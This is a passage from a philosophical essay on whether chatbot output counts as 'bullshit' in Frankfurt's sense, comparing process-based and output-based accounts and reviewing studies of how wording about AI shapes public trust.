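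A complaint about how a text was produced can often insult a person, even though a chatbot without attitudes cannot be insulted. A manager might tell an employee that her report is bullshit because a chatbot wrote it, when she may have checked every line or written every line herself. The manager would do better to point to a sentence and say what is wrong with it. Courtesy stops mattering only when no person has put their name to the text.

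Cohen hopes that discrediting the product will help end the process. This is plausible for human authors, who have reputations to protect, but a user who ridicules a reference invented by a model usually affects only the rest of that conversation. The model's developers can change how it works, but if they respond only to faults that readers notice, they may end up with a model that cites real articles that don't support its claims. It would be better to ask them to make the model look up and read every reference. Critics addressing people who control the process would therefore do better to criticise the process than the product.

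Investigators with access to a model's records can partly inspect how it produced a text, but someone who receives only the finished text is in the position Cohen described. *Measuring Bullshit in Language Games Played by ChatGPT* starts from that position. It compares the language of 1,000 scientific publications with that of scientific articles ChatGPT was asked to write, as examples of bullshit, on topics where it had no competence. Such a comparison might identify a typical style, but the sentence "The museum is closed on Mondays" has the same style whether or not anything checked it.

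### What readers infer from a text

Easwaran defends Frankfurt's concept as a useful tool, and does not claim that it matches everything people call bullshit. On his account, an honest speaker believes what she says and mainly intends her listeners to believe it because they trust her honesty. A liar has the same intention but believes what he says is false. Anyone else who makes a statement is bullshitting.

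This leaves two ways to bullshit. The Fourth of July orator mainly wants to look patriotic, not to have anyone believe his history. A party activist may want an undecided voter to believe that her party will make housing cheaper, yet have no idea what its policies would do to prices. She is bullshitting because she neither believes nor disbelieves what she says.

Listeners cannot observe any of this, but they can infer it. If a statement seems empty, the best explanation is often that the speaker never meant anyone to understand and believe it. Easwaran uses this to explain why people call a *text* bullshit, a habit that Cohen took as evidence for a sense of the word that ignores the speaker. But a specialist may earnestly try to explain something in jargon that her audience cannot interpret at all. In Easwaran's view, she is not bullshitting, though her audience can reasonably infer that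 she is.

Readers can still infer something from faults in machine-written text. An invented reading list is strong evidence that nothing checked it, although it is no longer evidence that somebody did not care. The inference from good writing to care has weakened more. Suppose that authors have checked 80 of every 100 reports a manager receives, and that 90% of the checked reports are polished but only 20% of the unchecked ones, because writing well takes effort. The manager then receives 72 polished reports that were checked and 4 that were not, so a polished report has about a 95% chance of having been checked. If chatbots make 90% of the unchecked reports polished too, she receives 18 polished but unchecked reports instead of 4, and the chance falls to 80%, the same as for any report, polished or not.

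People seem slow to make this adjustment. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), users commonly treat fluency and clear structure as signs of credibility, even when an answer is wrong. Experienced readers can also fail to notice that a machine wrote something. In a study Routledge describes, University of Reading researchers submitted AI-generated coursework in a range of modules. Markers missed 94% of it and graded it about half a degree class above the average student's work.

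Perhaps readers will come to expect less from polished writing. Easwaran thinks we would feel bullshitted if we learned that a loved one had used a chatbot to write an apparently heartfelt letter. If everyone knew about the practice and nobody hid it, we might come to see it as we now see singing someone a Paul McCartney song instead of writing one. Such openness would help with letters because the pretence was most of the problem. But if a traveller asks a chatbot when a museum opens and knows that the answer is a guess, she isn't deceived about the effort behind it, yet she still doesn't know the opening time.

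Easwaran's concept would not help her either. He imagines Mrs Smith, a teacher and skilled actor who has no curiosity about evolution and no opinion on it, but convincingly performs the reliable lecture notes her school provides. On his account she is bullshitting throughout, but her pupils still learn biology. He finds similar value in warning signs that businesses put up only because the law requires them. If bullshit can be this reliable, the word identifies something missing in the speaker but does not warn readers against trusting the text.

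### The case for calling it bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater want the word to do practical work. They argue that descriptions of a new technology guide how the public and policymakers understand it, and that "hallucination" suggests a system that normally perceives the world and has briefly gone wrong. In Scientific American they give three reasons for saying "bullshit" instead:

- Misleading terms make people more likely to misunderstand how the technology works.
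- A word from human psychology encourages people to treat chatbots as human. They mention the Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.
- Attributing agency to a program may shift blame away from its programmers and users.

The last two reasons also count at least slightly against their own proposal. "Bullshitter" is a word for people too, and someone who says that ChatGPT bullshitted her is blaming the program. "Bullshit machine", which they also use, is safer. An output-based account is safer still, because it criticises the text without mentioning an agent.

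Experiments can test whether any of these words changes what people think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 people answer questions before and after reading about AI. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred only to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no substantial difference to people's views, including how they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. Articles about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the experiment could detect a change. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, likewise found no overall difference in trust among 954 people who read humanising or plain descriptions of imaginary products.

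A longer explanation may have more effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people videos of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models. In a second experiment, with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This is the best evidence that a better description could make users more alert, but the video explained how models generate text, which a single word cannot do.

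None of these experiments compared "bullshit" with "hallucination" or followed people who see the same term every day for years, and Hou and colleagues allow that gradual exposure could have an effect. Comparing the two words directly would be fairly easy. Researchers could give people a mixture of true and false answers, tell some of them that the false ones are hallucinations and others that they are bullshit, and record which answers each group checks. If the harsher word made people distrust true and false answers equally, they would also reject true answers they could have used.

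### The case against

Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* (2024) reports that Hicks hoped the term "bullshit" might dissuade students from using the technology. By then, readers had opened the paper more than 400,000 times. Routledge cites surveys in which the share of undergraduates who had used generative AI for an assessment rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. These figures show no sign of the deterrence Hicks hoped for, but they don't rule out an effect, since usage might have risen even faster without the paper.

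Routledge thinks the label does harm in education because it helps "prohibitionists", who would ban AI from assessments and try to catch offenders, and "diversionists", who set tasks that AI cannot yet do or return to supervised exams. He would rather teach students how the systems work and how to question their answers. He proposes narrower terms for this, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanation and "botlicking" for flattery. These terms have a clear advantage, since they name specific faults that students can look for. But Routledge's figures, which concern how much students use AI and how rarely markers notice, are not evidence that the word "bullshit" strengthens anyone's case for a ban.

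In any case, calling machine-generated text bullshit does not settle whether people should use it. *Cut the Bullshit* mentions fears that generative AI will add to academics' overwork and destroy the reading and writing skills on which the humanities depend. A perfectly accurate chatbot could also destroy those skills. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that everything a language model writes is bullshit but still recommends using language models for things that users can check themselves.

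In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), Tigard separates the question of whether a text is bullshit from whether to object to it. He thinks recent critics conclude too quickly that language models are bullshitting. The output may resemble bullshit, but the models lack the aims of Frankfurt's bullshitter. He also argues that if people benefit from talking to a chatbot and nobody is harmed, there may be no need to interfere. This is sensible for a chatbot that suggests birthday party themes, but it is harder to apply to factual answers, because a user often cannot tell that an answer is harmless until she has found out whether it is true.

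### What would favour one analysis over another

One test is whether an account fits ordinary use. This counts against the soft account, since few people would call Claude's useful referee report bullshit. But it supports output-based accounts less than Wyatt suggests. He finds it natural to answer the invented reading list with "Enough with the bullshit ChatGPT", and his imagined user then tells ChatGPT to stop making things up and consult a reliable source. That complaint is about the process, and Fisher or Briciu could make it too. Easwaran would not mind much if his account failed this test, since he did not set out to describe usage.

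It also matters whether the people who use the word can tell when it applies, and that depends on what they can see. Cohen's and Cova's accounts suit a reader who has only the text. But a developer with a record of the model's searches may find Fisher's question easier to settle than Cova's question of whether the answer is interesting.

The analyses differ most in what their verdicts help people predict. Landes gives the example of a friend who always pretends to be an insomniac. If the friend lies that he slept three hours, a listener who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer, but she can infer nothing if he has no idea how long he slept and just picks a low number. Landes concludes that we should rely on a language model only for what is within our "epistemic reach", such as computer code we can run or a moral argument we can assess for ourselves.

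That is good advice about guesses, but too pessimistic about the kinds of answers that a model nearly always gets right. If a model has named the correct capital in 99 cases out of 100, its next answer about a capital is good evidence, whether or not the model cares about truth. A verdict on one text, by contrast, doesn't show whether later texts can be trusted. A user who learns that a reading list was bullshit can throw it away, but she still doesn't know whether to trust the list she asks for tomorrow. If she learns that the model wrote it without searching, she can judge tomorrow's list better, provided that unsearched lists do turn out to be worse. Researchers could test this by sorting a thousand answers according to each analysis and seeing which sorting best predicts errors in the next thousand.
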